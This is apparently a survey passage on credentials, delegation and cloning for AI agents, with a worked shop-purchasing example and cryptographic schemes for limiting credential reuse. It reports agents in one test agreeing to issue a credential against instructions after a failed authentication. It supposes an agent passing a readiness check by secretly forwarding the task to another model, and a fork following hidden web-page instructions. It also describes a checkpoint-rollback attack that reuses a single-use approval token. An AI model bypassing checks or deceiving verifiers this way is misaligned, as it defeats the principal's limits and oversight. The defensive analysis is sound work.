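Most researchers who design identity systems for agents instead give each agent a lasting identifier and attach its credentials to it. This makes it easier to hold agents accountable and revoke their credentials, but verifiers that see the same identifier can link the agent's visits.

In the framework of Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, an agent starts with a basic credential, which shows only that it belongs to a particular organisation. It uses this to get richer credentials, which can include authorisations, from another agent that acts as the organisation's issuer. When two agents from different organisations meet, each shows its richer credentials, and each must trust the ledger and the organisation that issued the other's credentials. How agents should find out which issuers deserve trust remains unsettled in the framework, though Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues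 suggest adapting the European Union's lists of trusted issuers.

They also tested whether language models could carry out the procedures. They described the steps in each agent's instructions and tried several OpenAI models. Each model ran the two procedures within an organisation 100 times each and the procedure between organisations ten times. Agents using GPT-4.1 almost always completed two of the procedures but often failed at the third, although the instructions were much the same. Some agents forgot data they had already received. Others misspelled part of a credential when passing it on, which made its signature invalid.

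In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed to issue a credential anyway, against their instructions. A shop shouldn't let a language model decide whether to skip a signature check, even though newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the old ones tested. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential routing into ordinary program code.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a DID with two keys. The agent's controller uses one to manage the identity, and the agent uses the other for everyday signing. Issuers certify which model the agent runs on, which tools it can use, how it scores on standard tests and which regulations it complies with. A verifier checks that the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers, that the credential belongs to this DID, and that the agent can sign a fresh nonce. Authentication therefore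 still depends on trusted issuers, although the paper's subtitle calls it "trustless".

AgentDID also checks the agent's current state. In a readiness test, the verifier might ask the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. In a context check, both sides hash their record of the conversation and compare the results to make sure the agent still has it in memory. A shop can use these checks to confirm that the agent is working properly, but not to find out whether anyone has allowed it to buy anything. An agent could also pass the readiness test by secretly forwarding the task to another model and signing the answer.

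Xu and colleagues measured the time and money required on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices on the main network. The whole check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents was running it or 50 pairs at once. That delay is acceptable for an agent that makes ten purchases a day, though it would be slow for a website.

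*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* separates permissions from identity credentials. A principal signs a "delegation grant", which lists what the agent may do and names the key the agent must use. The verifier needs a trusted root, such as the person or an organisation, and current information on which grants the signers have revoked. A blockchain can optionally hold fingerprints of the grants to make tampering evident.

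In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), an agent's owner uses their DID to issue a delegation credential to the agent's DID. The credential states a permission, a start time and an end time. A program on a blockchain carries out an action only if the owner is on record as owning the agent, the permission covers the action, the current time is between the start and end times, and the owner hasn't revoked the permission.

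Ramil and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose owner, Alice, lets it make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Trades above $10,000 must wait for 64 blockchain blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice revokes the permission five blocks after the agent submits such a trade, the revocation is final at block 25 and the trade fails. If she revokes it at block 50, the revocation is final at block 70, after the 64-block wait, which may be too late. Revocation is still much faster than waiting for the bank's next daily interval, although Ramil and colleagues report no measurements.

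The drawback is that a ledger entry connects the agent to its owner's DID. Even that entry may not be enough to hold the owner accountable, because a DID doesn't have to include a name. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show who is liable but can't make a pseudonymous owner pay, except from money the owner has locked up in advance.

| System | What the credential is bound to | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
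|---|---|---|
| Goodell and Aste | One key, with no provable link to the holder's other keys | The authentication provider, which trusts the issuer |
| Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues | The agent's DID | The ledger and the issuer |
| Xu and colleagues | The agent's DID and its everyday signing key | The blockchain and the issuers on the verifier's own list |
| *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* | The key named in the delegation grant | The root of the chain and the source of revocation data |
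| Ramil and colleagues | The agent's DID, with a link to the owner's DID | The blockchain and whoever connects the owner's DID to a real person |

In all five systems, the agent uses a private key to present its credential. The later systems add a public identifier to that key. A verifier can learn more about the agent from the identifier, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the key.

### Sub-delegation

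The purchasing agent may want help from a second agent, such as one that is good at finding cheap stationery. If it handed over its own key, the second agent could do everything it can. With sub-delegation, the second agent instead makes a new key pair, and the purchasing agent signs a child credential that gives the new key part of the purchasing agent's permission.

The authority in a chain of such credentials must never grow. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* writes the rule as

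scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ)

Here DGᵢ is one delegation grant, DGᵢ₊₁ is the next one down the chain, and a grant's scope is the set of things it allows. The parent grant, DGᵢ, must allow everything that its child, DGᵢ₊₁, allows.

For the purchasing example, the two credentials might look like this:

| | Parent credential | Child credential |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The bank | The purchasing agent |
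| Key it names | The purchasing agent's | The second agent's new key |
| Shop | The one shop | The same shop |
| Price limit | £20 | £8 |
| Purchases a day | 10 | 3 |
| Valid | Monday to Sunday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Further sub-delegation | Allowed once | Not allowed |

The second agent can spend at most £8 × 3 × 2 = £48. To buy something, it sends the shop both credentials and signs the shop's nonce with its new key. The shop checks the bank's signature on the parent, uses the key in the parent to check the purchasing agent's signature on the child, then uses the key in the child to check the signature on the nonce. It also compares the limits line by line and checks that neither credential has expired or been revoked. If the purchasing agent had written £25 in the child, its signature would still be valid, but the shop would refuse the purchase because £25 is more than £20.

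These checks don't take long. Across 1,200 requests with up to three delegations each, the prototype took about 7 milliseconds on average to verify a request without delegation and 51 milliseconds with three delegations. Recording the chain in a local file that stood in for a blockchain added about 24 milliseconds to a request, and a real blockchain could take longer. The prototype also left out the signature check for one of its two credential formats. In separate tests, it rejected grants with forged signatures or widened permissions.

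To enforce a shared limit, the shop has to count all purchases that trace back to the same parent. Comparing each child with its parent isn't enough. If the purchasing agent has a limit of ten purchases a day and gives three helpers four each, every child passes, but the helpers can make 12 in total.

Goodell and Aste's single-use keys avoid this problem, because an agent with ten keys can't split them to make 12. But handing over a key passes on the full £20 limit. To lower the limit to £8, the purchasing agent would have to sign a child credential with one of its keys, and the authentication provider would have to check that credential and certify "up to £8" to the shop. The published protocol has no such step, and adding it would create another small category.

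Otsuka and colleagues describe a more practical obstacle. Services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so they often can't automatically compare a child's permissions with its parent's. A program can check that £8 is less than £20, but it may not be able to check whether "stationery" falls within "household goods".

### Where the standards stand

Most of the standards work on agents' permissions builds on OAuth, a standard for giving an application access to something such as your calendar without telling it your password. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth worked well when a person gave permission to one application, but that no production-ready standard could trace a longer chain of delegation back to the person who started it.

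The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has proposed a way for an agent to get a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. It also has a standard for sending an approval request to the person's phone while the agent waits. Such requests would suit a purchasing agent that buys ten things a day, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with requests from agents that act much more often.

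The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is discussing several proposals. Its OAuth group held online meetings in September 2026 about whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it. The IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, included a session on delegation and on tracing what agents do. Afterwards, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why people want to identify agents and what that would mean for those the agents act for.

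The AI Identity Management System (AIMS), one of the broader proposals, combines existing standards and ties an agent's credentials to its owner. In April it was an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO Security". *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that by December it was part of the work of an IETF group on the identity of running software. Flanagan also describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

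The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues found it useful for orientation but lacking guidance on implementation. NIST has since started a series of blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

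*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), written with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes a way for an agent to access another company's service without an administrator setting up each agent separately. It is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, not delegation, so the purchasing agent would need another mechanism to prove that somebody had allowed it to shop.

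## Can an unbound credential pass from one agent instance to another?

An unbound credential can pass from one agent instance to another because it works for any agent that has its private key and the issuer's signature, whether that agent is a copy of the original or an unrelated agent. The same is true of the DID-based systems for agents. Whether copying an agent also transfers its credential therefore depends on whether the key is among the things copied.

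### What the second agent needs

To use one of Goodell and Aste's credentials, a second agent needs the private key xᵢ* and the bank's unblinded signature on the matching public key. It doesn't need the first agent's model, memory or device, or its principal's name.

The first agent can also pass on credentials that the bank hasn't signed yet. In the purchasing example, it can give a second agent all 70 private keys and the random numbers it used to blind the public keys. The second agent can then download and unblind each day's signatures itself. If it gets these keys and numbers on Monday, it has the permission for the whole week unless the bank stops signing.

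Nothing in the protocol reveals the change of holder. The bank has no further role after it posts the blinded keys with its signatures. The authentication provider receives a public key it has never seen before, with a valid signature and proof that the sender holds the private key, just as it would from the first agent. The shop sees only the authentication provider's signature on its nonce. An unfamiliar network address might look suspicious, but an agent's address also changes when its operator moves it to another server.

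### Five ways to get there

| What happens | What travels | Does the permission travel? | What the authentication provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies the weights alone | The trained numbers | No, unless the secret is in them | Nothing, because the copy can't sign |
| Somebody copies the weights, memory and key files | Everything the agent has stored | Yes | Valid signatures from either agent |
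| Somebody snapshots a running machine and starts it twice | Everything stored, plus whatever was in working memory | Yes | Valid signatures, perhaps with repeated "random" numbers |
| The operator starts many instances | The instructions and any secrets the operator supplies | Yes, if they all get the same key | Valid signatures from any instance |
| The agent sends its credential to an unrelated agent | Private keys and signatures | Yes | Valid signatures from the new holder |

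Copying only the model's weights doesn't transfer the credential, unless somebody has trained the model on text containing the key. The model may then be able to repeat the key.

If a copy of an agent includes its key files, the original and the copy can produce equally valid signatures. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent's directory copied to two servers. Both copies contain the same identifier, so it can't be used to determine which one should continue as the agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes including a hash of the model in each agent's identity record, but this doesn't help either, because an exact copy of the model has the same hash.

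Operators often start many instances to get more work done. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and warn that hundreds of instances with the same credential could swing a vote or inflate a reputation score. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. An operator can do this with computing power alone, without recruiting accomplices as a person would have to. Otsuka and colleagues think that limits on request rates make such attacks more expensive but don't prove that an instance is unique.

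An unbound credential works just as well for an unrelated agent, even if that agent runs a different model for a different owner and has no information about the first agent's work.

### How common shared and static keys are

Many agents already run on secrets that any copy of the agent can use. Otsuka and colleagues report a figure of 45.6% for shared API keys, taken from a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the figure more narrowly, as the share of respondents who rely on shared keys for authentication between agents. Only 21.9% of the teams surveyed treated agents as separate identities with their own credentials.

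A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that agents most commonly authenticated with static API keys, usernames and passwords, and shared service accounts. A static key stays the same until somebody replaces it, so a copy made months ago may still work.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools and data. The analysis found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a survey of the code-hosting site GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files. Of these, 2,117 were valid, so a credential can evidently reach strangers without any agent sharing it.

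### Weights derived from a key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties a model to a key more closely than other designs do, by calculating the agent's weights from its private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed public label, and W is the set of weights. HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret into a long string of random-looking numbers. The same key always gives the same weights, but nobody can recover the key from the weights.

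The agent registers on the test network of Solana, a public blockchain. It publishes its public key, a hash of its weights and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the same private key. For every later step, it has to sign with the private key and prove that it used weights with the registered hash. Somebody who copies only the weights can produce that proof but not the signature.

Anyone who copies the private key can sign with it and recalculate the weights. Suzuki accepts this risk and offers no way to recover from it. Two copies with the same key still can't create separate histories. When Suzuki submitted two next steps from the same starting point, the blockchain accepted the first and rejected the second. But two copies that kept each other up to date could take turns, and the record wouldn't show which of them had taken which step. The scheme proves which key the weights came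 from, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the agent.

Suzuki's method would also be hard to apply to a purchasing agent. Its network has only 416 weights, all random and untrained. A language model gets its abilities from training, so nobody could generate useful weights for one from a key in this way.

### Snapshots of a running machine

A snapshot saves the state of a running machine so that it can be restarted from the same point any number of times. Developers use snapshots to let an agent try several approaches to a problem or return to an earlier state after a mistake. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores an agent's files and process memory within milliseconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes one that forks an agent's environment while it is running. With older tools such as OpenHands, a developer had to stop the environment, save it and launch it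 again, which lost whatever was in memory.

A snapshot that saves a program's memory also saves the secrets in it. A program may encrypt its private key on disk, but it has to decrypt the key to use it, and a snapshot taken at that moment includes the decrypted key.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem at Amazon Web Services. The team wanted to start customers' programs faster by cloning a small virtual machine that had already loaded them. Cloning could take as little as four milliseconds. The paper notes that a snapshot copies secrets from memory into storage. Clones may also repeat values that should be unique, such as request numbers and nonces, and network connections are designed for a single client.

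Values repeat because many programs generate random numbers by stretching a short random seed, and two clones start with the same seed. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) investigated how reusing snapshots can break encryption and signing even when the long-lived key is good. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's random number generator produced identical bits each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot.

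If the purchasing agent forks just before it makes the next week's keys, the two forks may make the same 70 key pairs. Each would appear to have its own new credentials, but either could use the other's.

Repeated numbers can also give away the private key. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the signer chooses a new secret number k for each signature and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rx) mod q

Here h is the hash of the message, x is the private key, r is a public value calculated from k, and q is a public prime number. If two forks use the same k to sign different nonces, r is also the same, and anyone who sees both signatures can calculate

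k = (h₁ − h₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod q

x = (s₁k − h₁)r⁻¹ mod q

For example, suppose q = 11 and r = 5, and the forks sign the hashes 2 and 6 and get s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 10. The first formula gives k = 3, and the second gives the private key, x = 7. A verifier that saw both signatures could sign as the agent. Some newer schemes, such as Ed25519, avoid this by calculating k from the secret key and the message.

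Brooker and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. A program can mark the memory that holds its secrets, so that the system wipes it before taking a snapshot and each clone has to fetch its secrets again. Or the system can provide a generation number that changes when somebody clones the machine, so that programs can detect the cloning and get new random numbers. Both protect a careful operator from accidents, but an operator who wants duplicates can leave the secrets unmarked.

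### Restoring a permission the agent has already used

An operator can also restore a single agent to an earlier saved state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data. A manager approves the request with a single-use token, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after it received the token. The agent no longer remembers using the token, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

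Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services. When the server checked only the token's signature, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When the server kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. A used token has the same signature as an unused one, so the first result is expected even though it rests on only two attempts.

In another test, an agent made a payment and then went back to an earlier checkpoint. It paid a second time in all ten trials, but never in ten trials without a checkpoint. The bank looked for duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the agent made up a new number each time.

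Developers may have overlooked such problems because they think of credentials as settings. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that most work treats them this way and almost none covers retiring a token when the authority behind it ends.

### Four copies with one allowance

Suppose an operator runs four copies of the purchasing agent. Each copy counts its own purchases and stops at ten, and nobody else keeps count. In one day, they can make

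4 × 10 = 40 purchases

40 × £20 = £800

The person intended to allow at most 10 purchases and £200 a day. Over the seven days, the copies could spend £5,600 instead of £1,400, although each would be following its instructions.

If the fork happens partway through a day, the total for that day depends on what the copies remember. Suppose the original has made six purchases and all four copies remember them. Each copy has four left, so the total for the day is 6 + (4 × 4) = 22 purchases, or £440. From the next day, the total is 40 purchases a day.

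With Goodell and Aste's credentials, the four copies would share ten keys a day, so they would have to use each key four times. An authentication provider that recorded the keys it had seen would notice the reuse, but each copy could use a different provider, which would then see each key only once. To stop the extra purchases, the providers would need a shared record of used keys.

Copies are easier to notice when an agent has a lasting key. In Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built yet, an agent has a separate key for each service, and every signature includes a counter that must go up. If two copies both start at 57, each will sign its next request with 58. When the service receives 58 twice, it treats the agent as cloned and revokes the credential. This works because the service can tell that both requests used the same key, a link that single-use keys are meant to hide.

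### Pooling permissions

Two agents can pool their credentials without either giving up a key. In the wine example, agent A might have permission to buy wine for up to £20, while agent B has a credential showing that its principal is over 18.

1. The shop asks A for both proofs and sends a nonce.
2. A uses its credential to get an authentication provider's signature on the nonce, made with the key that means "may buy wine for up to £20".
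3. A forwards the nonce to B. B uses its own credential to get a signature made with the key that means "over 18", and sends it back to A.
4. A gives both signatures to the shop.

Both signatures are valid and cover the shop's nonce, so the shop knows they answer the same request. It can't tell whether they come from the same agent or the same principal, because Goodell and Aste left out the master secret that could have proved that they do.

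The shop could require a single credential that contains both facts. The bank would then have to check the customer's age and certify "over 18 and may buy wine for up to £20". This would prevent pooling but make the anonymity set smaller.

Pooling is most dangerous when two permissions that are harmless separately become harmful together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that splits into two branches, one allowed to read sensitive data and the other allowed to send data to outside addresses. Together, the branches can send sensitive data outside, although nobody has given permission for that. Zhu and Wang would require a single grant to cover the whole action.

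### Should a fork inherit its parent's permission?

Huang and colleagues propose giving every copy or fork its own identifier, with a link to its parent. This would help an investigator tell forks apart if they used their new identifiers. But a fork that still has its parent's private key can ignore the new identifier and sign as its parent.

Zhao and Zhao separate several operations that people often confuse:

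| Operation | What happens | Is it still the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process starts again in the same environment | Yes |
| Migration | The agent moves to a new model, server or other software | Yes, after checks |
| Replication | The same saved state runs in several places at once | The copies share a history, but none is the sole successor unless somebody coordinates them |
| Fork | Somebody creates a duplicate and governs it separately | No, it has a new identity and its own private memory |

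They use "fork" only for a duplicate under separate control. Four copies running under one operator would be replication, even if their memories diverged.

In Zhao and Zhao's migration procedure, the operator stops the old instance before the new one starts. The operator also raises a number called an epoch, and cooperating systems reject work from the old epoch. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that this can't control a detached copy that has working credentials. To stop such a copy, the service must reject it, someone must revoke its credential, or an outside authority must decide which copy counts. Goodell and Aste's blinded credentials can't be revoked immediately.

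The main argument for letting a fork inherit its parent's permission is continuity. The person gave permission to a shopper with certain instructions, and at the moment of copying, the copy has the same instructions and memory. Most people wouldn't want to approve their agent again every time its server restarted. Similarly, Brooker and colleagues say that a virtual machine restored from a snapshot is for practical purposes the same machine, as long as nobody can ever clone it. With cloning, there can be several successors, and continuity is a good reason to let one of them carry on, but not to give four of them a full allowance each.

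One argument for fresh authorisation is that forks become different from each other. One may read a web page with hidden instructions that the others never see, and then buy things the person doesn't want. Forking can also multiply spending beyond the total the person agreed to. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that partly follows this approach. When an agent forks, the system checks its permissions again and removes any that are expired, revoked or limited to a certain number of uses. But it could hardly do this for a bank's credential if the fork also received the file containing the private key.

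Zhu and Wang propose that a fork should divide its parent's authority. In their example, an agent allowed to spend 100 units splits into two branches. If each branch inherited the full allowance, the two could spend 200. To prevent this, a ledger outside the agents deactivates the parent and activates its children in one step, and the children's budgets can't add up to more than the parent had left. If the purchasing agent had made six of its ten purchases for the day, four forks would get one each. Going back to an earlier version of the agent wouldn't restore what it had spent.

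Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, through two interfaces. It didn't check who was calling or whether the caller had the right key, so a real system would have to add those checks. The ledger also has to record every agent's parent, which is the kind of link Goodell and Aste want to avoid. With their credentials, the parent could give each fork different keys and delete its own copies, but nobody could verify the deletion.

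Dividing the permission among forks that run at the same time is probably the best default, because it keeps their total within the limit the person set without requiring the person to approve each fork. A restarted or migrated agent can keep the whole permission if the old instance has stopped. Forks that need more than their parent had left should have to ask the person for it.

It is less clear who should decide. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, proposes assigning responsibility according to who has a key and who delegated it, so that courts wouldn't have to decide whether two instances are the same agent. Under this rule, the principal might have to answer for all 40 purchases despite agreeing to only ten. Investigators would also need to trace a signature back to the principal, which blinding prevents.

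The principal has the best claim to decide, since it is their money, and the permission could state whether copies may share it. But the bank and the shop can't enforce such a rule if they can't see the copies. In practice, the operator decides, because only the operator can know how many instances are running. Even operators often don't keep track. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations maintain a real-time registry of their agents.

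## Can reuse by copies be limited without identifying the holder?

Verifiers can cap how much a group of copies uses a permission without learning whose permission it is. The simplest way is to accept each one-time credential only once. More elaborate schemes keep the holder anonymous unless it exceeds the limit, which reveals its public key. None of these methods identifies which copy the principal meant to authorise.

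### One-time keys and a shared record

Suppose four copies of the purchasing agent hold the same ten single-use keys for the day from Goodell and Aste's protocol. If the authentication providers keep a common list of the keys they have seen and refuse any key already on it, the copies can make ten purchases between them, for at most £200, instead of the 40 they could make if only the copies kept count.

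This works only if every provider checks the same up-to-date list. If two providers keep separate lists, each key works once with each of them, and the copies can make 20 purchases. With four separate lists, the total is 40 again. If the providers share a list but update it every ten minutes, copies can still use one key with several providers between updates. To prevent this, a provider has to enter the key in the shared list before it signs anything. Every purchase then has to wait for that entry, and providers need another rule for when they can't reach the list.

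A provider that has lost its connection could refuse all purchases until the connection returns, but that would also turn away honest agents. It could accept only keys that the issuer had assigned to it in advance, so that its own list would be enough, but the issuer would then have to decide where the agent could use each key. Or it could accept small purchases and compare lists with other providers later, but blinding would protect cheats too, because the bank couldn't tell the providers whose key had been used twice.

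One-time tokens are already in wide use. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens across its devices in 2022. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that each user gets a limited batch of tokens, which the system renews, and that websites can't link the visits where the user uses them. Mozilla says these tokens have shown that rate limits help websites, but objects that they require the hardware manufacturer to control the user's device.

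### Unclonable group identification

Designers of electronic cash also had to deal with people who spend the same coin twice. One solution was to make the second payment reveal the spender. Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen (2006) applied a similar idea to access in a scheme for "unclonable group identification".

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) gives two uses for its method for limiting reuse. A sensor in a car might report road conditions every fifteen minutes without revealing which car it is in. If an attacker captures the sensor and sends large numbers of false reports, the traffic service should be able to identify the sensor. The method could also stop a million people from playing an online game on one licence.

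The sensor must give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid certificate. Such a proof normally needs a new random number each time, but in this scheme the sensor must calculate the number from a secret and the current time period, and prove that it did so. Two proofs in the same period therefore use the same number, and anyone who has both can work out the sensor's secrets.

A simpler proof of the same general kind shows how. The prover has a secret x and a random number r. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the prover answers

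z = r + cx mod q

where q is a public prime number. One answer doesn't reveal x, because r hides it. But if the prover answers two challenges with the same r, the verifier can calculate

x = (z₁ − z₂)(c₁ − c₂)⁻¹ mod q

For example, suppose q = 11, x = 4 and r = 8. The challenges 3 and 5 produce the answers 9 and 6, and the formula gives x = 4. A DSA key leaks in much the same way when two forks repeat a random number, but here the designers intend the leak.

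Anyone who can read the sensor's memory can still copy the sensor, so the name "unclonable" is misleading. Camenisch and colleagues explain that a clone shows up when it and the original report in the same period. If only one of them reported in each period, the copying would go unnoticed.

The scheme allows only one use per period, and it is slow. For each report, the sensor has to do 57 + 68k exponentiations, where 2⁻ᵏ is the sensor's chance of cheating successfully. Each exponentiation raises a number to a very large power, which takes a lot of computation. Camenisch and colleagues think k should be at least 20 and perhaps 60, which means 1,417 or 4,137 exponentiations.

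### A dispenser of n tokens

Camenisch and colleagues designed a faster scheme that allows n uses per period. The holder gets a dispenser from the issuer once, and the dispenser supplies n new tokens in every period without further contact with the issuer. For the purchasing agent, n would be ten and the period would be a day.

The agent gets its dispenser in three steps.

1. The agent has a secret key sk and a public key pk = g^sk, where g is a public number. The issuer keeps a record of whose public key this is.
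2. The agent and the issuer choose a random seed s together. The agent picks one number and hides it, the issuer adds another, and the sum is the seed. The issuer never sees it.
3. The issuer signs the pair (sk, s) without seeing either number. The agent stores both numbers with the signature, and keeps count of the tokens it has used in the current period.

To use a token, the agent first receives a random number R from the verifier. For token number i in period t, where i runs from 0 to n − 1, it sends back

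S = fₛ(0, t, i)

E = pk · fₛ(1, t, i)^R

S is the token's serial number, and E is a tag that hides the agent's public key. The function fₛ always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the outputs look random to anyone without the seed s. Camenisch and colleagues use fₛ(x) = g^(1/(s + x)), where x is a single number that encodes the inputs in brackets.

The agent also gives a zero-knowledge proof that i is in the allowed range and that it calculated S and E from the numbers the issuer signed, so it can't make up a serial number. Each period has exactly n serial numbers, so the (n + 1)th use has to repeat one.

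The verifier saves S, E and R in a database that all the verifiers share. If the same S arrives again, the second verifier will almost certainly have sent a different random number, R′, and received a different tag, E′. Dividing one tag by the other removes the public key:

E / E′ = fₛ(1, t, i)^(R − R′)

The verifiers can then calculate the hidden value and, from that, the public key:

fₛ(1, t, i) = (E / E′)^((R − R′)⁻¹)

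pk = E / fₛ(1, t, i)^R

This small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11 because the powers of g = 2 repeat after 11 steps. The secret key is 4, so the public key is 2⁴ = 16. Suppose the hidden value for this token is 8. If R = 2, the tag is 16 × 8² = 1,024, which is 12 modulo 23. If R′ = 5, the tag is 3. The verifiers divide 12 by 3 and get 4. The inverse of 2 − 5 modulo 11 is 7, so they raise 4 to the power 7 and get 8, the hidden value. They then divide 12 by 8² and get 16, the public key.

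With only one tag, the verifiers can't separate the public key from the hidden value. Nobody else can identify an honest holder either, because no authority has a special key for opening tokens, as one would if every credential contained the customer's encrypted name. Camenisch and colleagues also describe extensions that let the issuer trace all of a cheating holder's tokens, cancel the dispenser and prove to outsiders that the holder cheated.

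The agent needs 3 multi-base exponentiations to get a dispenser and 35 to show a token, and the verifier needs 20. A multi-base exponentiation combines several powers but takes about as long as an ordinary one. When n is 1, the agent needs 13, compared with at least 1,417 in the earlier scheme. That is an improvement of about 100 times by Camenisch and colleagues' own formula, though they call it an order of magnitude.

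Everyone has to agree on the time period. An agent that could choose between two labels for the same day would get 20 tokens. If a label were reused, an honest agent would repeat its serial numbers and look like a clone. Camenisch and colleagues suggest checking that the clock hasn't gone backwards and avoiding the changeover between periods. The bank would also have to add an end date to the purchasing agent's dispenser, which would otherwise keep supplying tokens after the seventh day.

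### Ten tokens and four copies

Suppose an operator copies the agent at midnight, so that all four copies have the same dispenser and have used no tokens. The result depends on whether the copies coordinate.

| | Copies that don't coordinate | Copies that divide the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens each copy uses | All four use 0 to 9 | 0–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 8–9 |
| Attempted purchases | 40 | 10 |
| Purchases if shops check the database first | 10, for up to £200 | 10, for up to £200 |
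| Purchases if shops compare records later | 40, for up to £800 | 10, for up to £200 |
| Does the owner's public key come out? | Yes | No |

Copies that don't coordinate expose the owner almost at once, because each starts with token 0. The second copy's first purchase repeats a serial number, and the tag it sends is enough to reveal the public key even if the shop refuses the purchase. The copies could pick their tokens at random instead, but this wouldn't help for long. If each of the four makes one purchase, the chance that all four tokens differ is

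(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / 10⁴ = 50.4%

so they would have about an even chance of exposing the owner after four purchases.

If four copies divide the ten tokens among themselves, no serial number repeats, so verifiers can't tell the copies from a single agent. But the copies can still make only ten purchases in total. The cap also holds when the operator makes the copies partway through the day. If the original has used six tokens, the copies have only four left to share. If each copy kept its own count instead, each could make four more purchases, bringing the day's total to 22.

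These schemes limit how many times a credential can be used, but they don't determine which copy is the rightful one. Suppose a thief copies the dispenser and uses all ten tokens early in the morning. When the person's own agent tries to buy something at nine, the shop refuses and the database reveals the person's public key. The bank can then tell that somebody has copied the dispenser, but not which purchases were the thief's. The person may have to explain a breach of the limit that their own agent didn't cause.

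The dispenser also provides less privacy than Goodell and Aste wanted. Anyone who gets the seed can calculate every serial number the agent has used and look them up in the shared database. An official who forced the owner to hand over the dispenser would get a history of the agent's purchases. With separate single-use keys, the agent could delete each key after using it.

### Restarts and accidental reuse

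An agent can repeat a token by accident. Suppose its server crashes at noon, after three purchases, and the operator restores a snapshot from eight in the morning. The restored agent has no record of using any tokens, so it starts again from token 0. Under the basic scheme, this accidental reuse looks the same as cloning and reveals the principal's public key.

Camenisch and colleagues anticipated this with a sensor that resets and forgets that it has already sent a measurement. In their extended scheme, the designer allows m accidental repeats, or "glitches", in each monitoring interval, such as a month. The consequences depend on how many there are:

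- With no repeats, nobody can link any of the tokens.
- With one to m repeats, the holder stays anonymous, but the verifiers can tell that the repeated tokens belong together.
- With more than m repeats, the verifiers can calculate the holder's public key.

To make this work, each token carries a second tag:

K = L · fₛ(2, t, i)^R

L is a pseudonym that stays the same for the whole monitoring interval. Two uses of one token reveal L by the same algebra that revealed the public key in the basic scheme. To find the public key, the verifiers must also solve for m additional unknown values, so they need more equations. If m = 2, two repeated tokens give them four equations with five unknowns. A third repeated token gives them six equations with six unknowns, which they can almost always solve.

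The allowance counts repeated tokens, not restarts. The restored agent above could repeat tokens 0, 1 and 2 before it reached one it hadn't used, and with m = 2 the third repeat would expose its principal. It would be safer to save the count outside the snapshot before each purchase, so that a crash wasted at most one token. Dropped connections are also a risk, because if the shop sends a new R and the agent answers with the same token, it creates the pair of tags that reveals a key.

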